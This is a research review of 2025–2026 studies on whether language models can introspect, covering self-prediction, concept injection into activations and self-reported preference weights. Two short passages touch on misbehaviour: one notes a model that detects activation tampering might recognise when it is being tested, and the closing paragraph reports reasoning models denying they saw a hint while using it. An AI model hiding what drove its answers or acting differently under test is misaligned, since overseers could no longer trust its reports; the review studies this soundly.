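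Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think that introspection requires more than privileged access. The model must also represent its internal states *as* internal states. A model that classifies a review as positive uses its activations to do so, but nobody would call that introspection. Similarly, a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too large might be very reliable without representing anything as an internal state.

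The definitions give different verdicts on the same two abilities:

| Definition | Inferring temperature from one's own sentence | Predicting the second character of one's response |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan: the state helps cause an accurate report | Introspection | Introspection, if the model simulates its response |
| Binder and colleagues: a stronger model with the same training data fails | Not introspection, if the other model sees the sentence | Introspection, if GPT-4o is a fair outsider |
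| Song, Lederman and colleagues: no equally cheap outside process is as reliable | Not introspection | Not introspection, if the outsider can run the model |
| Singh and colleagues: privileged access and a representation of the state as such | Not introspection | Unproven |

### Predicting one's own errors

If a model had privileged access to whether its answers are correct, it could warn of its own errors better than any outside checker. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no sign of such access. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from an MMLU exam question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

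These two figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would have done about as well as either model. The two models would probably have tied if neither had learned much about which questions Llama would fail. AUROC would have been a better measure, because always predicting success would score no better than chance.

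When the researchers also showed the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the material, since it got 83.5% of the questions right. Knowing the subject evidently helped more than having written the answer, but Llama could still have some private information about its own errors.

The practical case for an outside checker is stronger. Xiao and colleagues trained the small Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models and tested it on answers from two others. On Phi-3-mini's answers, the checker's AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.643 for Phi's own P(True), the probability it assigns to its answer being right. On Qwen3-32B's answers, the figures were 0.877 and 0.861. The checker had an advantage, because the two models weren't trained to judge their own answers. But the results suggest that developers who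 want to catch errors may do better to train one checker for many models than to rely on each model to judge its own answers.

### Questions that only one model gets right

A model may have privileged access even when an outsider predicts the model's errors equally well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked by Consensus* that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions. An outsider can therefore predict a model's errors quite well just by predicting its own.

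Researchers tested this with probes on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained self-probes on the activations of the model that would answer the questions, and other probes on the activations of different models reading the same questions. All the probes had to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. On the full set of questions, the self-probes had no consistent advantage.

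The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the self-probe beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%, but it had no advantage on math.

The 5% is not a difference in AUROC. It is the share of the outsider's distance from a perfect score that the self-probe closed:

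share closed = (self-probe AUROC − outside AUROC) / (1 − outside AUROC)

When the researchers added the larger Qwen-3-32B as a possible outsider, the self-probes' AUROC leads for the three models were 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine leads were still statistically significant. The largest, for Gemma on trivia, closed 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outsider and 0.53 for the self-probe. Any privileged information in these probes was therefore very weak.

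Testing only on questions where one model succeeds and the other fails may also be unfair to the outsider, because its best clue is whether it would succeed itself. Suppose two models each get 50 of 100 questions right, and both succeed or both fail on 80. A probe that perfectly detected the outsider's own success would correctly predict the other model's result on those 80 questions, but it would be wrong on all 20 disagreements. Some of the self-probe's lead could therefore come from the outsider's clue being misleading on the selected questions.

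The math result is some evidence against this objection. Ashuach and colleagues chose the math questions in the same way, and the self-probe did no better than the outside probe, so choosing questions on which the models disagree doesn't always give the self-probe a lead. But the outside probe can only be misled if the outsider's activations contain information about which questions the outsider itself will get right. There may be little such information before a model starts working on a math problem, so the handicap might still explain part of the self-probe's lead on factual questions.

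Ashuach and colleagues respond to a different objection, that disagreements are harder to predict. They argue that this should hurt all the probes equally, whereas the outside probes lost more. But outside probes would also lose more if the choice of questions made their signals misleading. A better test could take questions on which Gemma and Llama disagree and compare Gemma's self-probe with a probe on a neutral outsider such as Qwen, whose success on those questions isn't automatically the opposite of Gemma's.

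Kadavath and colleagues compared two models on trivia questions that only one of them got right. This comparison avoids the problem because it uses no outside probe that could be misled, and it suggests that there is a small amount of model-specific information about facts.

That information may reflect little more than which topics a model knows well. Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to their names and nouns and trained new probes on the model's activations for those words. On the factual datasets, the new probes kept 54% to 75% of the advantage over guessing that probes had with the full questions. An outsider with a detailed enough record of the model's past answers might learn the same thing.

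### Models that solve the problem when asked how sure they are

A model's stated confidence may not reflect all the information in its activations. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for privileged access in what models say about themselves. They gave 20 models questions from six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming, and asked each model to say yes or no to whether it could answer each question.

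Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. If Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it can't, Claude should be more likely to get it right. They measured this with Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 if the more confident model always does better and 0 if there is no relation. The average was 0.037 on a set of factual questions, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on the MATH dataset.

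Even these small values may not reflect knowledge of particular questions. A model that fails everything and always says "no" would look well calibrated next to a strong model that always says "yes". When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

The exception came from pairs in which only one model was trained to reason (median τ = 0.129). When both models or neither had this training, the relation was not statistically significant. The researchers found the cause in the models' reasoning. When asked only whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported how it went.

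A model's warning can be very useful to a user when it is based on a real attempt at the task. But it doesn't show that the model knew its abilities beforehand, and an outsider who read the attempt could give the same warning. Researchers who want to test advance knowledge have to prevent the attempt, as Barkan and colleagues did by turning reasoning off for their Python tasks.

Moran and Whiting also asked some models the same question 20 times, to get a finer measure of confidence than a single yes or no. The average confidence of all the models still predicted a model's success better than the model's own confidence did in six of seven comparisons. For GPT-4o on MATH, the AUROC was 0.742 for the group average and 0.630 for GPT-4o itself. A model's confidence therefore seems to reflect mostly how hard the question is for models in general.

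The pairwise test is coarse, though. When a model answers "yes" to both an easy question and a doubtful one, the test doesn't show which answer the model is more confident in. It could easily miss an effect as small as the one Ashuach and colleagues found with their probes, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Labels made from a model's activations

Ji-An and colleagues tried to test access to activations more directly, in a 2025 study that Singh and colleagues re-examine. The task works like this:

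1. The researchers give a model sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and save its activations.
2. They choose a direction in the activations and divide the sentences into two groups, according to how far each one lies along that direction.
3. In a new prompt, they show the same model some of the sentences with their group labels.
4. They ask it to label a new sentence.

Models did much better than guessing, but this isn't necessarily introspection, even though the labels come from the model's own activations. Those activations depend on the sentence, so the labels may also follow something that any reader can see. In one version, the researchers found the direction by training a probe to detect unethical actions, so a model could get most of the labels right just by judging whether the action was wrong.

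Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction in the model's activations, but it was unrelated to ethics. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label.

Another version used the direction along which the activations varied most. Here, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input embeddings, the fixed numbers that represent each token before the model processes the text. The classifier matched or beat the model's own accuracy, so the input alone was enough to do the task.

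They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who asked models to predict how strongly they would hold on to a remembered fact when the prompt contradicted it. A classifier that saw only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models. On one version of the task, it scored 57% and Gemma 3 27B scored 48%.

These controls show that the original results don't establish privileged access, but the models may still have it, because a model could use its activations even when the input would have been enough. The shuffled labels are also a harsh test, since they may produce a direction that the model never uses. A convincing positive result would need a label that the model can report and that the text doesn't reveal. Concept injection meets this requirement because the added vector appears nowhere in the text. However, Singh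 and colleagues found that models often reported an injection when they had only been given a suggestive prompt.

### A positive result without training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report that current models have privileged access without any special training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- The model predicts a particular word of its own reply.
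- It predicts what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it.
- It sees one of its replies and picks the question that produced it from several paraphrases.
- It writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

In a test of 11 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Flash, a model on average predicted itself better than the other models predicted it (*p* = 0.021).

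The outsiders had a much harder task than in Binder and colleagues' experiment, because they received no training on the target's behavior. GPT-4o has little chance of guessing the fifth word of a reply by Llama if it has never seen how Llama writes. Naphade and colleagues also compared each model with the average of the other models, which is easier to beat than the best of them.

Unlike Song, Mahowald and Hu, they also did not control for similarity between models. In the clue task, a copy of the model that wrote the clues has the same word associations as the original. A very similar model would have nearly the same associations and might guess just as well. Nearly every model also scored above 90% on this task, which leaves little room to detect an advantage.

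One of their results compares GPT-5.2 only with itself. Its predictions of what it would decide after reasoning about a dilemma were closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues say this "definitively shows" that models have access to their long-term behavior. But asking for a prediction may just have led GPT-5.2 to give less extreme probabilities, which tend to score better on their measure of distance. Another model trained on GPT-5.2's past decisions might also have predicted its eventual decisions just as well.

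## Can a model notice a change made to its internal state?

If a model reports a concept injection more often when there is one than when there isn't, it must be getting the information from its activations, since the text doesn't reveal the injection. Researchers disagree about which models can do this and whether it counts as introspection.

### How the test works

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To inject the concept "bread", he proceeded like this:

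1. He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. The result is a vector that represents bread.
2. In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials.
3. He asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. While the model processed this question and wrote its reply, he added the bread vector to the activations at the same layer.
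4. Another Claude model graded the reply, which had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought and name bread or something close to it. A reply that mentioned bread first and claimed to notice it afterwards was a failure, because the model could have noticed the word in its own text.
5. He repeated the conversation without an injection to count false alarms.

The injection itself is a simple addition:

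*h*′ = *h* + *α* × *v*

Here *h* stands for the original activations, *v* for the concept vector and *α* for the strength of the injection.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. None of the released Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 trials. For Opus 4.1, the most effective layer was about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best. The model detected random vectors only when they were much larger, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials.

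Lindsey counts a report as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** The report is correct.
- **Grounding.** The report would change if the internal state changed.
- **Internality.** The state influences the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model has registered the state as its own state before or while reporting it.

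To illustrate the last one, Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", as it would anyway, and the stimulation supplies "love". The report is correct and depends on the internal state, but the model never recognized that state. Asking instead whether there is an injected thought makes this explanation less likely, because a push toward the word "bread" doesn't directly produce the word "yes". Lindsey regards this as only indirect evidence and says he did not demonstrate a metacognitive representation.

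### Detecting a change and naming it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of the injections and Llama 31.7%. Neither model raised a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 trials without an injection, so its true false-alarm rate could be almost 10%.

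These figures include detections where the model named the wrong concept, so they are not comparable with Lindsey's 20%. Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time and Llama at most 12.9%. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. A model that could partly read the concept should make related guesses, such as "cake" for "bread". Naming the concept correctly needs no special ability, because the injected vector is still active while the model writes and makes words like "bread" more likely. The models named the concept correctly much less often when the researchers stopped the injection before the reply. When the researchers put the word "Bread" into the conversation beforehand, naming improved more than detection at every layer.

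Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, found a possible exception. They tested six models that take both images and text, showing each a plain gray image during the injection. Gemma 3 27B named the exact concept in 31.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but in only 3.3% when asked for the first word that came to mind. If the vector only made the word more likely, the two rates should be closer. The comparison is imperfect because a model may favor certain answers when asked for any word, as "apple" shows. None of the other models that could follow both prompts showed this advantage for the question about injected thoughts. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61.3% of the injections but named the exact concept in only 3.3% of trials.

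Gemma's success was also fragile. When a picture of some other object replaced the gray image, the rate of correct reports fell from 34.7% to 2.7%, under a scoring rule that also accepts close matches. With stronger injections, Gemma's answers more often described the concept as something it saw in the gray image.

### A null result on Llama 3.1 405B

An independent researcher who tried to repeat Lindsey's experiment on Llama 3.1 405B got no successes in 400 trials. A trial counted as a success only if a single reply was coherent, claimed a detection, named the concept and did so immediately. Under weak injections the model's replies were coherent but didn't mention the concept, while under strong ones it named the concept in the middle of nonsense.

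The choice of layer is a simpler explanation for the null result than the one the researcher suspected, that Anthropic's post-training gives Claude an ability Llama lacks. To match Lindsey's setting, the researcher injected at layer 84 of 126, about two thirds of the way through, and also tried layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama does best at layer 30. Its detection rate was 4.3% at layer 70, and it identified the right concept 0.7% of the time at layer 80. At that rate, 400 trials would contain about three successes, so finding none is not very surprising. The researcher also tested only two concepts, on a compressed version of the model.

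Strengths are even harder to match than layers. Lindsey multiplied the concept vector by 2 or 4. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues instead scaled it to 20% of the size of the activations, because the length of Gemma's concept vectors grows about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41. A strength of 4 can therefore disturb the activations by very different amounts in two studies, or even at two layers of one model.

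### A signal that the reply does not show

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) injected the concept vector only while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation, whose text was fixed, and removed it before asking about the injection. Any effect on the answer therefore had to come from what the model had stored while processing the earlier text. The study also measured the probability of "yes" instead of waiting for the model to say it.

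For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an injection raised this probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. Someone who read only the replies would have found no detection. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and summarized Lindsey's findings. With the document, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one, so the document did much more than make the model more likely to agree in general.

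A correct explanation was not essential, however. Accuracy was highest, at 84%, when the prompt gave meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". Accuracy here is the average of the success rates with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%. Projecting the activations of intermediate layers onto the vocabulary showed a strong "yes" signal that faded in the last few layers.

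The same document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, reducing accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A score that far below 50% means "yes" was about 24 percentage points more likely without an injection than with one. A team would therefore find detection only in Qwen if it used the document and only in Llama if it didn't. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran the Llama test with only three versions of the concept vectors, but the difference is large.

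The Qwen result also warrants caution because injection made "yes" up to 25.8 points more likely on confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, though it hardly affected questions with obvious answers. With some prompts, this shift was larger than the one on the question about injection.

### A general push toward "yes"

An injection might make a model say "yes" to anything. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found exactly this in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the model's preference as

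preference = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

Without an injection, the preference was −3.96, a strong "no". The strongest injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19. If any rise counts as a detection, the model is right 97.3% of the time at this setting. But the same injection raised the preference by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) again found that a general shift toward "yes" fully explained this model's apparent detections.

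Lindsey had checked for this bias with 20 unrelated questions and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Introspection or entropy?* objects that counting answers can hide a shift. A rise of 3 in the preference for "yes" raises a probability of 20% to 83%, but raises 0.1% to only 2%, which a small sample could easily miss. The objection is correct, but it doesn't show that Claude has the bias. Without an injection, Claude also rarely answered "yes" to the detection question, so a general shift would explain the result only if "yes" was much rarer on the unrelated questions.

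The same article tested 14 open models and proposed that injection makes a model less certain of its answers. Injection moved answers to obvious "no" questions toward "yes", and generally moved answers to obvious "yes" questions toward "no". Averaged over the models, it shifted answers to the detection question no more than answers to the factual questions. But the results varied widely between models, from +4.14 for a small Qwen model to −2.83 for a larger one. The test also covered seven depths and five strengths of injection, so detection at only a few of these settings might not show up in the overall result.

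Lederman and Mahowald used control questions closer to the original. They asked Qwen whether *another* model had received an injection, whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. At layer 30, with the strongest injection, it claimed to feel hands 29% of the time and answered "yes" about the cow 16.3% of the time. These rates were lower than the detection rate at that layer, so some detection remains after allowing for its bias toward "yes", but less than the headline rate of 53.9% suggests.

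The evidence against a general bias is strongest for Gemma 3 27B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between their vectors in one direction and then the other. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs, whereas a single direction in the activations that pushed Gemma toward "yes" would push it toward "no" when reversed.

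Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that random vectors of the same relative size never made Gemma report an injection, which is evidence against explaining that result as uncertainty caused by any large disturbance. Concept vectors also never made Gemma answer "yes" to any of 100 factual questions whose answer was "no". Researchers therefore can't assume that a bias found in Llama 3.1 8B exists in every model, but it is a good reason to run these controls on each one.

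### Asking where the change is

Another way to avoid the bias is to ask a question that can't be answered with "yes". Hahami and colleagues altered the activations for one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which one had changed. The model failed another test of noticing an injection in the same paper, but on this one it was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the researchers injected at later layers.

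The researchers attribute the effect of depth to the number of layers that remain after the injection. An early injection leaves many layers in which attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) can carry information about the change to the end of the prompt, while a late one leaves too few to turn that information into an answer.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* combined both kinds of question. It injected a concept into the activations at one of ten tokens or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". On average, Gemma 3 12B located 66% of the injections and correctly answered "none" in 88% of the trials without one. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 44% and 63%. The results depended strongly on how the positions were labelled. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama wrongly reported a change in 87% of the trials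 without an injection. The study also used only the 300 concepts that each model located best, so typical concepts would give lower scores.

Rubin and colleagues question how much ability a model needs to locate a change. As described earlier, how well the OLMo 3 32B base model picked the altered sentence out of nine depended heavily on the layer. Even before any training, when the network's weights were random, a probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. With shuffled labels, the probe scored 11.3%, about the same as guessing. In another experiment with random networks, some of the information remained after 256 more tokens.

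An untrained network has no knowledge of itself, but it still carries information about where the change was made, because each layer passes its activations on to later tokens and an added vector four times as large as a typical activation leaves traces. Training matters for reporting the location, since the model learned to answer the question long after a probe could read the location almost perfectly. But learning to report such an obvious trace is much less than being able to explain one's own reasoning.

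### What post-training changes

Lindsey found that base models could not do the detection task, and Macar and colleagues found the same for the base version of Gemma 3 27B. It claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often in trials with one. The assistant version detected around 39% of injections at the researchers' standard setting, with no false alarms. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found a similar rate, 44.7%, at the same layer of the same model.

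Macar and colleagues traced the ability to a particular stage of training with OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published the model at each stage. This table gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate:

| Version of OLMo 3.1 32B | Detections minus false alarms, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| After training on example responses | −11.5 |
| After further training on preferences | +9.8 |
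| Researchers' own preference training | +14.4 |
| Researchers' training on the preferred responses only | −13.5 |

Preference training makes the better of two responses more likely relative to the worse one. Training the model to imitate only the better responses did not produce the ability, so it seems to depend on the contrast between the two. The model kept the ability no matter which subject the researchers removed from the training data.

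The researchers also examined how Gemma produces its answer. Certain features in the later layers, which they call gates, promote "no" by default. A concept injection activates a very large number of weaker features in earlier layers, which together suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the main gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed values into trials without an injection, Gemma reported one up to 25.1% of the time.

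Resetting the gates had much less effect on naming than on detection. In a version of the test that made the model begin its reply by saying it had detected something, its accuracy at naming the concept fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and naming are largely separate.

Post-training can also hide the ability. Developers train assistants to deny having thoughts, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this interferes with the test. They removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests. At a lower strength than before, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

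In another experiment, the researchers trained a single vector to improve Gemma's answers, which raised detection by 75 points on new concepts without adding false alarms. They conclude that ordinary prompts reveal only part of what the model can do. The refusal result supports this conclusion more directly than the vector result does, because they trained the vector on correct answers to the same task.

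Base models fail to detect a change, but OLMo can locate one before it has been post-trained. These results don't conflict, because a model that says "yes" too readily will fail a test that counts false alarms but can still pick out the changed sentence when told that there is one.

### Could the injection cause the report directly?

*Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes a problem for any experiment that changes a model and then asks it about the change. The change may cause the model to report its internal state correctly even though that state plays no part in producing the report. For instance, fine-tuning a model to take risks might separately teach it to call itself risk-seeking. The model might then keep saying so even if it no longer tended to take risks.

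Naming is very vulnerable to this objection, because a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely. Morris and Plunkett argued that detection is not vulnerable to it, because bread has nothing to do with having received an injection. A reader of their article offered a counterexample. Someone bets a playwright $1,000 that he can't work the word "aardvark" naturally into his play. The play has a scene in which a scientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks what he feels, so the playwright has the patient answer, "Yes, I see an aardvark." The patient says "yes" only so that he can mention the aardvark. A model inclined to mention bread might likewise say "yes" because this lets it talk about bread.

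Morris and Plunkett accepted that a model may report an injection only because the report lets it mention the injected concept. Lindsey responded with a prompt that told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so a model biased toward mentioning bread could answer "no" and still do so. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of the injections. Macar and colleagues told their models that mentioning any concept would be penalized, and the models still detected injections without false alarms. A bias toward mentioning the injected concept therefore seems unlikely to explain most detections.

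*Introspection or entropy?* asked models about one concept, such as oceans, while injecting either that concept or an unrelated one. None of the 14 models leaned significantly further toward "yes" when the concepts matched. This is good evidence that the models could not identify the injected concept. They may still have noticed an injection, because a model that detects only that something is unusual would respond the same way in both cases.

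Causal bypassing is easier to test with internal values that researchers can set precisely. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report the activation of a single neuron. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely followed the neuron's natural values. But when the researchers replaced the value while the model was running, reports on neurons in late layers mostly failed to follow the new value, so the models must have been estimating the activation from something correlated with it. Including replaced values in the training fixed most of the problem.

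Their method gives a useful way to interpret results:

| Reports follow natural values | Reports follow replaced values | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The report bypasses the state |
| No | Yes | The model detects anomalies but can't read its normal states |
| Yes | Yes | The report depends on the state |

Concept injection tests only replaced values. A model could notice every injection and still be unable to report anything about its ordinary activations.

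Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary use. He wrote the single word "bread" as Claude's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked Claude whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called it an accident. When he injected the bread vector before that word, Claude was more likely to say it had meant it. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect. This suggests that Claude checks its earlier activations to judge whether an output was its own. The injection worked best at a different layer than in the main experiment, which suggests a separate mechanism.

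### Does noticing something odd count as introspection?

A model can pass Lindsey's test by noticing that something is unusual, without recognizing that someone has altered its activations. Singh and colleagues tried to separate these two abilities by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but put an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X" at the start of the prompt.

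Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they had to choose between an injection and no injection, but they also often labeled the odd prompts as injections. That error counts little against the models, because neither option described what had happened. When given a third option for changes to the text, Llama did little better than chance and favored "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed this version.

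Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits a general sensitivity to irregularity, which is a fair objection to the claim that models know their activations have been altered. But a model could recognize an odd prompt by reading it, without introspection. Models that failed to do so may not have understood the three options, in which case the test reveals little about their access to internal states.

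Even a perfect score would not meet Singh and colleagues' definition, which also requires the model to represent its internal states as internal states. They call this second-order computation and compare it to a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Researchers would need evidence of a separate internal process, because a simple mechanism that detects changes could give the same answers.

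*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* rejects the contrast between anomaly detection and introspection. It argues that noticing an internal change is introspective if the model's report depends on the change, doesn't rely on its earlier output and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. The paper identifies one small group of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that affects whether the model reports a change, and another that affects which position it reports. Macar and colleagues' gates are also evidence that detection involves more than one step. Measuring another detection rate won't settle whether such a mechanism represents the model's state *as* a state, because that depends partly on what "represent" means.

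A model that reliably noticed tampering with its internal state could raise an alarm, which may help with safety. But it might also recognize when researchers are altering its activations to test it. Neither ability would let the model explain why it made a decision.

### Which conflicts are real?

| Model | Test | Criterion for success | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | Is there an injected thought? | Detects it, then names it | Yes, about 20% of the time |
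| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | Same | Detects it, even with the wrong name | Yes, up to 53.9%, partly from bias |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | Same | Same | Yes, up to 31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (independent attempt) | Same, at later layers | Detects and names it at once, coherently | No, 0 of 400 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | Was there an injection earlier? | "Yes" becomes more likely | Yes, with a suitable prompt |
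| Llama 3.1 8B (Hahami and colleagues) | Is there an injected thought? | Larger shift than on factual questions | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Hahami and colleagues) | Which of ten sentences changed? | Better than 10% | Yes, up to 88% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | Is there an injected thought? | More detections than false alarms | Yes, but only after post-training |
| OLMo 3 32B base (Rubin and colleagues) | Which of nine sentences changed? | Better than 11% | Yes, 37.7% or 89.6% by layer |
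| Llama 3.1 70B (Singh and colleagues) | Injection, odd prompt or neither? | Tells all three apart | No |

Many of these verdicts differ because the studies use different criteria. Hahami and colleagues' two results are compatible, since a bias toward answering "yes" can hide detection without affecting which sentence the model chooses. Lindsey counts a detection only if the model also names the injected concept correctly, while Lederman and Mahowald don't require the correct name, so their rates measure different things. Singh and colleagues accept that models sometimes notice injections, and mainly dispute what this shows.

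The disagreement about bias is partly real. Hahami and colleagues and *Introspection or entropy?* found that injection moves models toward "yes" on factual questions whose answer is "no". Lederman and Mahowald found that it made "yes" less likely relative to "no" on such questions. The results may differ because Lederman and Mahowald read the probabilities at intermediate layers, whereas the other two studies measured the preference at the output.

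The results also show a real disagreement about whether detection and naming go together. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, prompts that improved detection tended to improve naming too (a correlation of 0.68), but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found no significant relation in two larger models. Their document also had opposite effects on Qwen and Llama, which is a real difference between the models with an unknown cause.

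For Llama 3.1 405B, the conflict probably comes from the choice of layer. Researchers could resolve it with little effort by repeating the strict test at layer 30 with more than two concepts.

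## Can a model describe its own trained habits and recognize its own writing?

Fine-tuning changes a model more lastingly than concept injection does, and researchers can also test whether the model can report this change. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behavior. The models could then report their tendency with considerable accuracy, although neither the training examples nor the question named it.

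Asking a model for numbers is a stricter test than asking it to choose between two labels, because it could easily pick the right label for a bad reason.

### Reporting the weights behind a decision

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chooses between two condos that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave him a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute, and he picks the condo with the higher score:

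score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅

Here each *w* is a weight and each *x* is the condo's value for that attribute on a common scale. If the weight for ceiling height is −80, high ceilings count strongly against a condo. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing the weights.
2. They had the models make 50 new choices for each character and calculated the weights that best explained those choices.
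3. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute.
4. They measured the correlation between the reported weights and the calculated ones.

This design rules out several ways of guessing. The models couldn't rely on common sense, because Macbeth is as likely to want a small condo as a large one. They also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because those were in other conversations. As a check, the researchers asked the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the same questions.

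| Whose reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Model also trained on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 is well above what guessing would produce, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The best result for people on this kind of task is about 0.80. The models' result still goes beyond Binder and colleagues' finding that models can predict their own responses, because a weight never appears in a response.

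Plunkett and colleagues also tested characters that were absent from the training, so the models had to rely on their own ideas about what each character would like. Training on correct reports raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense could produce both the choices and the reports. Part of the gain may come from learning how to use the scale. A model might write "80" for price because price matters a lot, then learn to write "−80" because a high price counts against a condo.

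Cash and Oppenheimer tested ordinary preferences in *Worth the Weight*. Models and 436 people chose between homes that differed in six attributes, then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. GPT-4o's stated weights matched its choices significantly less well than people's did. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did as well as people or better.

This doesn't contradict the positive result for GPT-4o, because a model can do worse than people and still have some self-knowledge. GPT-4o's 0.46 for ordinary preferences is also far below 0.80. But the order of the tasks matters, because a model that can still see its earlier choices when it states its weights can work the weights out from them, as can anyone else who reads the conversation. The newer models' advantage could then come from being better at analyzing a record of choices.

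### Explanations that leave out an influence

In the best-known negative result, Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models' explanations left out cues in the prompt that had changed their answers. Those models are long outdated, but *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later work in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then used the hint.

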